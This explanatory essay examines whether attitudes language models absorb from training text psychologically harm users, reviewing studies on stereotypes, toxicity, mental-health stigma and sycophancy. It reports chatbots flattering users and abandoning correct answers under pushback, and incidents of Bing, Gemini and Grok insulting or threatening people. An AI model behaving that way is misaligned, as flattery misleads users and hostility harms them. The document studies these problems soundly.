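# Whether attitudes absorbed by language models cause psychological harm to their users

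## The claim and the chain of causes it needs

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and hold a conversation. The writing that models learn from comes largely from the web and contains insults, stereotypes and condescension as well as facts. Critics have warned since about 2020 that models absorb these attitudes, repeat them to users, and so cause psychological harm.

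That warning is a causal claim that depends on several things all being true. Researchers have studied what models produce in much more depth than how it affects people.

### How a model comes to have an attitude

An "attitude" in a language model is a stable tendency to express a particular view, value judgment or tone, whether or not the model feels anything.

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in an enormous number of passages, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more probable. The procedure does not check whether the passage is fair or true. If "gun" often appears soon after "mentally ill" in those passages, a model that predicts well has to make "gun" more probable there. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in DeepMind's risk survey *Ethical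 and social risks of harm from Language Models*, pointed out that a model can therefore do well by its training objective and still reproduce harmful stereotypes.

In the next stage, post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers. They also use this stage to suppress abuse, so an attitude from the pretraining text may reach users unchanged, in a milder form, or not at all. Post-training can also add tendencies, such as sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user), which can arise because people often rate agreement highly. A sycophantic chatbot may well hurt someone, but such a case is poor evidence about the effects of contempt in the pretraining text.

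An absorbed attitude is one that a model gets from its training text. An installed attitude is one that an experimenter or developer gives the model through instructions or selected suggestions. An experiment with an installed attitude can show how a slanted model affects its readers, but it doesn't show that the models people ordinarily use are as slanted.

The research often refers to two kinds of text. Toxic text is insulting, hateful or threatening, and researchers usually find it with an automatic classifier, a program that scores each passage. Demeaning text treats a person or group as lesser, with or without rude words. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of the race to build ever larger models, gives the example of calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", which no list of banned words would catch. Classifiers can also rate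 harmless text as toxic. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports scores from Perspective API, a classifier that rates online comments from 0 to 1. "I am a person" scored 0.08 for toxicity and "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62. A count of toxic output can therefore miss politely worded demeaning text and include harmless self-description.

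### What the papers of 2021 observed and what they foresaw

The claim took its present form in the two papers of 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Bender and colleagues called it "well established" that large language models show bias, including stereotyped associations and negative sentiment toward particular groups. They expected models to reproduce and even amplify the biases in their training text, and people to spread the resulting text. They wrote that readers who belong to a stereotyped group "may experience the psychological harms of microaggressions", meaning small everyday slights, and of stereotype threat, the pressure of a negative stereotype about one's own group. Other readers might pick up the stereotype, or have an existing one reinforced, and then discriminate. They based the psychological claims on existing research on slights and stereotypes and reported no experiment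 with readers of machine-written text.

Weidinger and colleagues were more explicit about what they knew, labelling each of their 21 risks "observed" or, if it needed more work to establish, "anticipated". Six of the entries that concern users show how they applied the labels.

| Risk | Label | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | GPT-3, a 2020 model, likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases |
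| Toxic language | Observed | Models produced abuse from innocuous prompts; Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted hate speech |
| Material harm from poor information | Observed | In a test by medical practitioners, a chatbot endorsed a fictitious patient's suicide |
| Leading users to unethical or illegal acts | Observed | GPT-3 barely beat chance at matching virtues to actions |
| Overreliance on a system that seems human | Anticipated | People gave more credit to information from human-like chatbots |
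| Exploiting users' trust | Anticipated | People disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one |

Oddly, the "observed" rows rest almost entirely on what models produced, while the studies of people appear in the "anticipated" rows. For toxic language, the survey mentions one report that a model's output caused offence, and describes psychological harm only as something such language "risks causing". The "observed" label therefore shows that models emit toxic text, but not whether the text injures anyone. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges earlier lists of AI risks, started from a later version of the same taxonomy, in which stereotypes and hate speech are still labelled "observed". Readers could easily take the word to cover injury to people.

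### The five links

Spelled out, the claim needs five links:

1. The training text carries an attitude.
2. The model acquires it.
3. The model expresses it to ordinary users.
4. The user's views or feelings change.
5. The change is bad enough to count as psychological harm.

For example, a woman with schizophrenia might ask a chatbot whether to tell her new flatmates about her diagnosis. The chatbot might advise her to mention that she takes her medication, so that they will feel safe around her. The advice is polite, but it rests on the assumption that she would be dangerous without the medication.

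Text that could teach a model this assumption is easy to find. Hutchinson and colleagues examined online comments from a contest on toxicity classification. Annotators had marked as toxic 21% of the 4,889 comments that mention mental illness, compared with 8% of the whole collection. Even after the researchers balanced the sample so that comments with and without such a mention were toxic equally often, words about guns, homelessness and drugs were over-represented in the comments that mention mental illness. These comments are only a proxy for a chatbot's training text. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) presents a benchmark of 470 texts, 87 of which carry stigma. Of those 87, eight show pity or condescension and seven treat people as dangerous. The benchmark includes both polite and hostile stigma, but it doesn't measure how common stigma is online.

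The claim also requires the model to acquire the attitude. Hutchinson and colleagues gave BERT, a Google model from 2018, sentences with a blank to fill in, built on phrases such as "a person with depression is". For most of the disability phrases, a larger share of BERT's ten most likely words for the blank was negative than for phrases that mention no disability. These results match the comments, which fits the claim, and the researchers call the data a likely explanation. Showing that the text caused the attitude would require changing the text and retraining the model.

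Most of the evidence that current chatbots express such attitudes comes from surveys designed for people. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) described fictional people to models and asked, for instance, how willing the models would be to work closely with them. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers about a person with alcohol dependence 43% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 79% of the time. No model stigmatised a person with ordinary daily troubles.

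In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) had eight models write out their reasoning before answering questions of this sort, and found far more stigma in the reasoning than in the answers. One model accepted a woman with depression into the family because her illness is treatable, which implies that an untreatable illness would justify turning her away. The flatmate answer follows the same logic. But the main count includes statements of "low" stigma, and when only moderate or worse statements are counted, the rate for the Llama models falls to about that of their final answers. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the eight models tested, did the full coding after a check against human annotation. The researchers work for BetterHelp, which sells therapy. No model wrote that recovery is impossible or that illness is a weakness of character, both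 familiar forms of contempt.

The models stigmatised similar conditions in similar ways. Sankar and colleagues suggest shared biases in training data as the reason, but they also mention shared training objectives, and their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The results also don't show what the woman with the flatmates would read, because a survey question about a fictional stranger differs from a request for advice, and users may never see the model's reasoning.

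### Taking over a view, feeling hurt, lasting impairment

If she does get the contemptuous answer, she may come to believe that people with schizophrenia are dangerous. She may feel humiliated for an evening, or she may withdraw from her friends, stop seeking treatment, and still be worse off months later. Writers on the subject tend to call all of these outcomes harm without distinguishing them, although any of them can occur without the others. For example, a person may well feel hurt because she rejects the view.

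Clinical psychologists have a four-stage model of how people internalize a stereotype, which Goepfert, Conrad von Heydendorff and colleagues (2019) set out in *Effects of stigmatizing media coverage on stigma measures, self-esteem, and affectivity*. A person is aware of the public stereotype, agrees with it, applies it to herself, and finally suffers for it, for example through lower self-esteem. *Dignity in mental health care* describes a similar progression, in which someone who believes "I'm dangerous" isolates herself as a result. Someone who enters the sequence will not necessarily reach the end of it.

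Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, drew a related distinction for machine output. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour toward the stereotyped group, while experiential harm is the negative feeling a person reports on encountering the output. They complained that much of the literature "simply presumes" a negative impact, and their own experiments with image-search errors found clear experiential harm but little sign of pragmatic harm. Pragmatic harm often falls on someone other than the reader. If one of the flatmates read a similar answer and moved out, the woman would be harmed. Neither term covers lasting impairment in the reader, which is probably what most people mean by "psychological harm".

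A third usage of "harm" does not depend on any effect on the reader. Work on algorithmic fairness speaks of representational harm when output stereotypes, misrepresents or demeans a group, and on that definition the flatmate answer does harm as soon as a model produces it. One can defend this as a moral judgement, but it cannot support a claim about anyone's state of mind. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) reviewed the definitions in use and found that these focus on observable behaviour and often leave causation implicit. They proposed also counting changes in thought and feeling, and listed existing questionnaires that could measure them, including ones on distress and social anxiety.

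How bad a change must be to count as harm is partly a matter of convention. The EU's AI Act offers one threshold, banning certain manipulative systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, such harm can be psychological, and whether it is significant depends partly on its severity and context. A humiliating evening would probably not meet this threshold, but abandoning treatment might.

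### Telling cause from coincidence, and large from small

Much of what is known about stigma and well-being comes from correlations. *Determinants of changes in self-esteem after remission of first-episode psychosis* reports that patients whose internalised stigma fell tended to gain self-esteem. Stigma may have been lowering their self-esteem, but low self-esteem may also make people more likely to believe the worst about themselves, and recovery may improve both. The paper adds that the questionnaires for stigma and self-esteem overlap considerably, so some of the correlation may come from measuring the same thing twice. A correlation between chatbot use and poor well-being would also be hard to interpret, because people who already feel bad may use chatbots more.

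A randomised comparison avoids this problem by assigning people to exposures by chance. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the exposure. Goepfert and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients with depression to one of three films of about four minutes. One presented a pilot's depression as a main reason for the 2015 Germanwings plane crash, another covered the Fukushima disaster, and the third reported on a congress about depression. Agreement with stereotypes rose more after the Germanwings film than after either of the others, while negative mood rose after both disaster films. If the researchers had used only the congress film for comparison, they might have blamed stigma for a rise in negative mood that bad news produces anyway. They found no significant effect on self-esteem or on patients'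 tendency to apply the stereotypes to themselves.

The meaning of a randomised result therefore depends on the comparison. To test the flatmate answer, researchers would compare it with a respectful answer that gives the same practical advice. Comparing it with no answer would not separate the effect of the contempt from the effects of everything else a chatbot does. A single session also cannot show what months of such answers would do.

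Studies often report the size of a difference as an effect size, written *d*:

*d* = (average of exposed group − average of unexposed group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If scores on a distress scale have a standard deviation of 10, and the exposed group averages 35 while the unexposed group averages 30, *d* is 0.5. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average exposed person scores higher than about 69% of the unexposed group. At *d* = 0.2 the figure is about 58%, and with no effect it is 50%.

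A small *d* can still matter at the extremes. Suppose clinicians worry about anyone whose distress is at least two standard deviations above the unexposed average. About 2.3% of unexposed people score that high. A shift of 0.2 raises the share to 3.6%, and a shift of 0.5 raises it to 6.7%. In a very large audience, either increase would put many more people above the threshold, provided that the shift lasts and is as large for people near the threshold as for everyone else.

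## How attitudes in training text carry over into a model

Researchers test whether training text gives a model an attitude by training copies of the same model on different text and comparing what the copies write. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly with models much smaller than commercial chatbots. Attitudes carried over in their experiments, but how much of them remained depended largely on post-training. In one experiment, training on abusive web text made the finished model less abusive.

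### From predicting text to voicing an attitude

During pretraining, a model is trained on passages by many writers who disagree with each other. To predict the next word well, it has to use whatever the passage so far reveals about the writer. For example, more abuse is likely after three lines of an abusive forum post, but not after the first lines of a medical leaflet. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, therefore has no single attitude. It can continue a text in many voices, and the prompt makes some of them more probable.

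The helpful assistant is one of those voices. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a particular role. Attitudes toward people should work the same way. If the woman with schizophrenia asks a base model what to tell her flatmates, the chance of a condescending answer depends on how often that kind of advice is condescending in the training text.

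Post-training then changes the probabilities, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model practises predicting example answers, which people or other models have written. This works like pretraining on a much smaller and more carefully chosen text. In preference training, people or automated judges compare pairs of answers, and the procedure makes the preferred kind more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate program, the reward model, learns to score answers as the raters would. Training then pushes the assistant toward high scores while penalising it for moving far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal outcome:

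new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model initially gives the woman a condescending answer 30% of the time and a respectful one 70% of the time. If the ratings favour respect strongly enough to make the respectful answer's factor 20 times the condescending one's, condescension drops to about 2%. If raters mildly prefer the condescending answer, perhaps because it sounds caring, and its factor is 2.7 times the respectful one's, condescension rises to 54%. If the ratings don't depend on condescension, it stays at 30%. Even a suppressed answer keeps some probability, so another prompt or further training might bring it back.

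### Pretraining attitudes in the finished model

Tice and colleagues tested whether dispositions from pretraining survive. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The training data differed only in its text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added about 1% machine-written documents to the ordinary text. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

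The researchers then described scenarios to each base model and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant. On scenarios that the added documents covered, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered text 31%. Extra documents about bad behaviour raised the rate to 51%, and extra documents about good behaviour cut it to 9%. These results are causal evidence, which the comparison of BERT with online comments could not provide. On scenarios that the added documents did not cover, the documents about bad behaviour made no difference, but those about good behaviour still cut the rate from 40% to 6%.

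All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The advantage from good examples in pretraining persisted. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given extra good examples. The model given extra bad examples also behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Bad examples had a lasting negative effect only in some variants where the researchers added them late in pretraining.

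These results concern text about machines, and contempt for people may be less likely to survive post-training. The safety examples in this post-training dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language and had little to do with the behaviour in the test scenarios. Developers do train models against insults, so post-training would do more to counter a tendency to insult people.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about one billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% of the total. They then gave the models prompts designed to draw out toxic continuations and used Perspective API to score the output for toxicity.

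Base models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, at least until 4chan made up 20% of the training data. After the researchers tried to make the models less toxic, those trained on more 4chan text wrote less toxic text than the others. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a test set about minority groups and people with disabilities.

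| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding the internal activity that accompanies toxic text and shifting the model away from it as it writes. A second set of prompts gave the same reversal in every row.

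Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has separate internal directions, so concepts overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction overlaps heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity is imprecise. More toxic examples give toxicity a clearer direction. In support of this, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity distinguished toxic from harmless text more accurately in the model trained with 4chan data. The benefit peaked when 4chan data made up roughly 10 to 15% of the training text, then shrank as the share increased.

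The gain from supervised fine-tuning was under two points, and strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The models were also very small by current standards. Because the experiment used Perspective API for scoring, it provides little evidence about polite contempt.

Training on toxic text predictably leads to toxic output only in base models, which few people use. In a finished assistant, the amount of abuse in the pretraining text doesn't even predict whether toxicity will rise or fall. Tice and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the model that saw more of their bad examples also ended up below the baseline. Pretraining text still matters for attitudes that post-training doesn't target. Condescension toward people with a mental illness may well be one of these, because safety training and toxicity filters are aimed mainly at open abuse.

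### Attitudes that arrive with the example answers

Post-training also adds attitudes its designers never intended to teach. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on one of two popular sets of example answers, WildChat (real conversations between users and a chatbot) or Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers).

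Developers use WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, but training on each collection also passed on a stance on immigration. With WildChat, the smallest model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, neutral answers hardly became more common, while supportive ones rose by 15 points. Both changes matched the training examples, as 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive.

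Preference training on two standard datasets changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the small shifts to the data. The preferred and rejected answers in most pairs differed in style or length but took much the same stance, so the ratings rarely favoured one stance over another. The researchers also built 9,453 pairs of answers with opposing stances. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, strongly reinforced a stance the model already had but moved it only part of the way toward the opposite one. Ratings can therefore change an attitude if raters judge answers by it. To remove the assumption behind the flatmate answer, raters would have to notice it in polite, practical advice.

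A model may also exaggerate the mix of views in its examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They trained three base models on these sets, using five sequences of post-training methods, and calculated

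agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group

If 70% of the examples follow group 1 and the trained model's agreement with that group is 0.85, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.15. On reworded versions of the training questions, every model amplified the imbalance for every pair of groups. The amplification remained when the researchers compared the full probabilities of all the answers, so it was not just an artefact of models always giving their single most probable answer, which turns a modest lean into a uniform one. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions that the training had not covered, the models' views moved in the same direction but by less, and the imbalance was not amplified.

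This experiment's imbalance was in the post-training examples, so the result doesn't show that chatbots exaggerate the attitudes of the web. Opinions also differ from prejudice, and the models' scores on standard tests of social bias did not consistently vary with the opinions they had picked up.

Text can pass on an attitude without stating it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a theory in clinical psychology that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable, shapes how a person reacts to, copes with, remembers and explains events. For each of six such beliefs, they generated about 343 brief reactions to everyday events like a late bus. Words that name the belief occurred in at most 1.2% of these reactions. They fine-tuned each of ten models on one belief at a time, then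 gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which every question offered six answers, one for each belief.

Before training, the models chose the belief 16.7% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on questions about topics the training didn't cover, such as coping and memory. After training, they chose it 31 to 41% of the time. The belief also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models with the "incapable" belief chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models with the "capable" one. The effect weakened but persisted when the researchers presented the reactions as another person's thoughts, and the models' judgements about other people shifted as well.

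A filter for rude words would let all of these replies through. If attitudes toward other people spread in the same way, mild and well-meant text about mental illness could teach a model that patients are fragile or dangerous. However, Wu and colleagues tested only beliefs about the self, and each of their training sets reflected a single point of view. When they replaced some of the replies with ones expressing a different belief, the effect weakened. Web text mixes conflicting beliefs, so pretraining probably instils any one of them less efficiently.

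Later training can hide an attitude without removing it. Liu and colleagues trained some models to favor one political party, then reversed that lean with further training. They then partly undid the last round of training by scaling down its changes to the model's parameters. In models that had gone through two opposing rounds, this switched 48 to 59% of the answers back to the earlier side. In models whose two rounds had favored the same party, it switched at most 1%. Two models that give nearly the same answers can therefore respond very differently to later adjustments.

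### The attribution problem

A user who receives a condescending answer cannot tell from its wording how the attitude got there. The flatmate answer might come from web text that links schizophrenia with violence, or from an example answer that makes the same assumption. Raters might have preferred it because it sounded responsible, or the developer might have instructed the chatbot to mention safety whenever a user brings up a psychiatric diagnosis.

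Instructions can have effects quite similar to those of training. Wu and colleagues also put the belief into the prompt of a model that had not been trained on it. The most effective prompts moved its questionnaire answers by 7 to 21 percentage points, compared with 14 to 24 for training, and reproduced most of the changes in behaviour. Someone who saw only the answers would have trouble telling whether a model had been trained on the belief or prompted with it.

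Models can also pick up attitudes from example answers written by other models. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had models with a political, educational or religious lean answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models acquired the same lean even though the training data contained no opinion questions. An attitude in one company's web text could therefore reach another company's chatbot if that chatbot is trained on answers from the first company's model. This is another possible reason why the eight models that Sankar and colleagues tested stigmatised similar conditions.

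Researchers can separate the sources of a model's attitudes when its developer publishes the training data and the model after every stage. They can then look for the stage at which an attitude appears, or change one source and hold the others fixed. Few developers publish that much, and the makers of the leading commercial chatbots do not. Audits of deployed models record their output, which isn't enough to determine where an attitude came from. Even comparing stages may leave the source unclear. If condescension first appears after supervised fine-tuning, the model may have learned it from the fine-tuning examples, or the examples may have led it to adopt a condescending voice already present in the pretraining text. Bhatia and colleagues did not try to separate what their models had learned in pretraining from what the examples added.

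The source of the contempt in a model's answer makes no difference to the reader, but it matters for judging whether models absorb contempt from the web and for choosing a remedy. Filtering web pages would do nothing about a condescending instruction and might do little about condescending examples.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is the tendency whose origin researchers have traced most closely. Most of them blame ratings, since raters tend to favour agreement.

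Shapira and colleagues worked out how raters' slight preference for agreement can make a model much more likely to agree with mistaken users. Reward models usually rest on the assumption that the gap in reward between two answers determines how often raters prefer one to the other. If raters choose the agreeing answer over an equally good correction 55% of the time, the reward model will score agreement higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. When β, the weight that preference training gives to reward, is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*², or about 7.4. A model that agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time. The effect nearly vanishes if the starting model almost never agrees, because training can only reweight answers that the model already gives.

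Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, though weakly and unevenly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human ratings. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest where the user was right, and agreeing was therefore correct. For mistaken moral claims, it was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and slightly negative in a collection that sampled raters from five countries to capture diverse values.

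*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most sycophancy was present before preference training, which suggests that ratings are not its main cause. The study covered three model families whose developers had published every training stage, and tested whether models gave in on factual questions, echoed opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the advice test, base models scored between 41 and 53%, fine-tuned models scored between 75 and 84%, and later stages changed little.

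Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy because the word covers two behaviours. In one, a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", pulls the model toward B. Every base model they tested did this, and a professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. This is expected of a program that predicts text, because a web page that gives an expert's answer usually goes on to confirm it. The other behaviour is dropping a correct answer when the user objects. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they had been least sure of, and between 6 and 52% of those they had been surest of. This behaviour was already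 present after supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training reduced it in one model family and increased it in another.

In these open models, ratings explain less than they do in the usual account. They may still have had an indirect influence because, as Yang and colleagues point out, much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training. Human raters' tastes could therefore have entered through the example answers. The models that the two groups followed from stage to stage all had between three and eight billion parameters, and nobody outside the leading companies can repeat the comparison on those companies' chatbots.

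Sycophancy is therefore only partly an absorbed attitude. The tendency to go along with a claim in the prompt qualifies, because it exists before any post-training. Flattery and backing down when a user objects also come largely from text, but from text that developers selected or generated for post-training. Where a model agrees more because raters rewarded agreement, it has learned from approval and not from an attitude in a text. Contempt on the web plays no direct part in these behaviors, but a sycophantic model could still go along with contempt that the user expresses. Yang and colleagues found that base models already tended to accept the premise of a user's statement without questioning it, so a model may accept a user's premise that she is a danger to the people she lives with.

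## How often users meet hostile or stereotyped output

An attitude that survives training can affect users only if it appears in the answers they get. Researchers audit models for this by collecting their output and counting how much of it is hostile or stereotyped. Openly abusive answers seem to be uncommon in current chatbots, although nobody has measured the rate well. Stereotypes are much easier to find, especially in stories, judgements about people and personal advice.

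### What an audit measures

Researchers audit a model by writing a fixed set of prompts, sending each one many times, and having a classifier or human raters score the answers. They repeat each prompt because a chatbot's answers vary partly at random. To detect an attitude toward a group, they often send two versions of a prompt that differ in one detail, such as whether the user mentions being autistic.

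An audit measures how often a model produces hostile or stereotyped output in response to the audit's own prompts. How often users meet such output also depends on how often they send similar prompts. If a model answers one kind of question condescendingly 10% of the time, and one conversation in 1,000 contains that kind of question, then about one conversation in 10,000 contains the condescending answer. Few audits include data on how often users ask such questions, because usually only the companies that run chatbots can observe this.

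In most audits only researchers and classifiers read the answers, so even a good estimate of exposure is not an estimate of harm.

It also matters whether the user asked for the output. Hostile output is solicited if the user requests it, as when a novelist asks for a racist character's speech, and unsolicited otherwise. The warning about psychological harm mainly concerns unsolicited output, because someone who asks for an insult expects one and can stop asking. Solicited abuse can still hurt a third person if the user passes it on.

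Many cases fall between requested and unprompted output. A user who swears at a chatbot may get a rude reply without requesting one. A teacher may ask for a story about a struggling pupil without specifying the pupil's ethnicity, leaving the model to choose it. Audits that use prompts designed to draw out abuse, like those Li and colleagues used on their small models, show how easily users can provoke a model but provide little evidence about ordinary use.

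### Open hostility in ordinary conversations

No company or research group appears to have published current figures on how often chatbots insult or threaten users who did not ask for it. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for a different problem, chatbots undermining users' own judgement.

The closest figures come from *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public between April 2023 and October 2025. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, flagged 1.6% of the chatbots' messages and 4.1% of the users' messages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' messages and 2.9% of the users'.

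These percentages probably greatly overstate hostility toward users. Neither tool distinguishes text the user requested from text they didn't, or insults aimed at the user from insults between characters in a story. OpenAI's tool also flags sexual and violent content. On Detoxify's separate scales, the chatbots' messages scored higher on average for obscenity than for insults, and higher for insults than for attacks on someone's identity. The tools also rank the chatbots differently. Detoxify flagged Claude most often, at 6.4% of messages, while OpenAI's tool flagged Grok most often, at 6.3%, and Claude at only 3.1%. Claude's figures are based on only 946 conversations. But people choose which conversations to share, and Yan and colleagues think this lowered the toxicity they found.

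On all five services, chatbots wrote more toxic text in conversations where the user did too, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Users may have asked for toxic text, or the chatbots may have responded rudely to rude users. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) offers some evidence against the second explanation. Its chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments online. Participants trolled or were hostile in 21% of the conversations, and the chatbots typically replied calmly. However, the researchers had set them up to encourage reflection, so an ordinary chatbot may react differently.

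A very low rate could still affect many people. If one reply in a million were abusive, a service that sent a billion replies a day would send 1,000 abusive ones. Publicly reported cases show that such replies occur, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because people report shocking conversations and not uneventful ones.

### Four episodes and their causes

Only the earliest of the four best-known episodes has a well-established origin in training text. Luda Lee, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, expressed disgust at lesbians and contempt for Black and disabled people. Its maker, Scatter Lab, withdrew it in January 2021, about three weeks after launch. The company had built it from private messages on KakaoTalk, and it picked its replies from about 100 million sentences that young women had written there. Some users had tried to provoke it, but the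 contempt came directly from human writing. Current chatbots compose their replies word by word, and post-training has more opportunity to change what they write.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot scolded and threatened users and urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft blamed long conversations, which it said could confuse the model and lead it to take on the tone of the user's messages. It then limited each conversation to five questions. Users extracted the chatbot's instructions, which called for positive and engaging replies, so the instructions are an unlikely source of the hostility. A model trained on online arguments might well continue an argument with a user, but Microsoft never published evidence about where the behaviour came from.

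The clearest case of unsolicited hostile output is a reply from Google's Gemini in November 2024. A graduate student in Michigan was asking it homework questions about ageing adults when it called him a burden on society and told him to die. Google called the reply nonsensical, said it broke the company's rules, and took steps to prevent similar output. Google did not publish a cause, so nobody outside the company can say whether training text, post-training or a technical fault was responsible.

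In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public replies on X. xAI traced the behaviour to a change in the chatbot's instructions that was active for about 16 hours. The new instructions were not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so extremist posts could set the tone of its replies. Grok must have learned to write such text in training, but the new instructions made the abuse far more likely without any change to the underlying model.

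### Stereotypes in stories

Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, traced how open abuse declined in OpenAI's models. They gave 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, phrases to complete, such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", along with matching phrases about men and people in general. A program grouped the 450,000 completions by topic. It found 15 groups centred on rape, 14 of them from GPT-2 and the earlier GPT-3 models, and none from GPT-4 or later.

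Completions about men and women still differed. With GPT-5, 701 of 10,000 completions about men named breast cancer, while none about women did. Three classifiers rated the largest group of these texts as harmless. Wyer and colleagues call the pattern discriminatory because the disease overwhelmingly affects women. A more innocent explanation is that health advice often includes the sentence "men can get breast cancer" because the fact surprises people. The result is better evidence of a limitation in the classifiers than of contempt, since a program that scores one text at a time cannot detect a difference between thousands of texts about men and thousands about women.

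Stories can carry stereotypes in the same way. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) analysed 150,000 classroom stories of up to 100 words, written by five models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For each of 15 school subjects, one prompt asked for a story about a student who excels, and another for a story about a star student who mentors a struggling one. The models assigned characters to these roles. Maria was the struggling student in about 93% of the stories in which she appeared, compared with less than 25% for Sarah. Only 47 stories mentioned Native Americans, and more than three quarters of those treated them as a historical subject.

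No single story about Maria is insulting, and a user who asked for one or two could not notice the pattern, though a school that used hundreds might. Vassel and colleagues argue that such stories could make students feel they do not belong, but they base this on earlier research on stereotypes and tested no students. They also deliberately chose the most egregious stories as examples.

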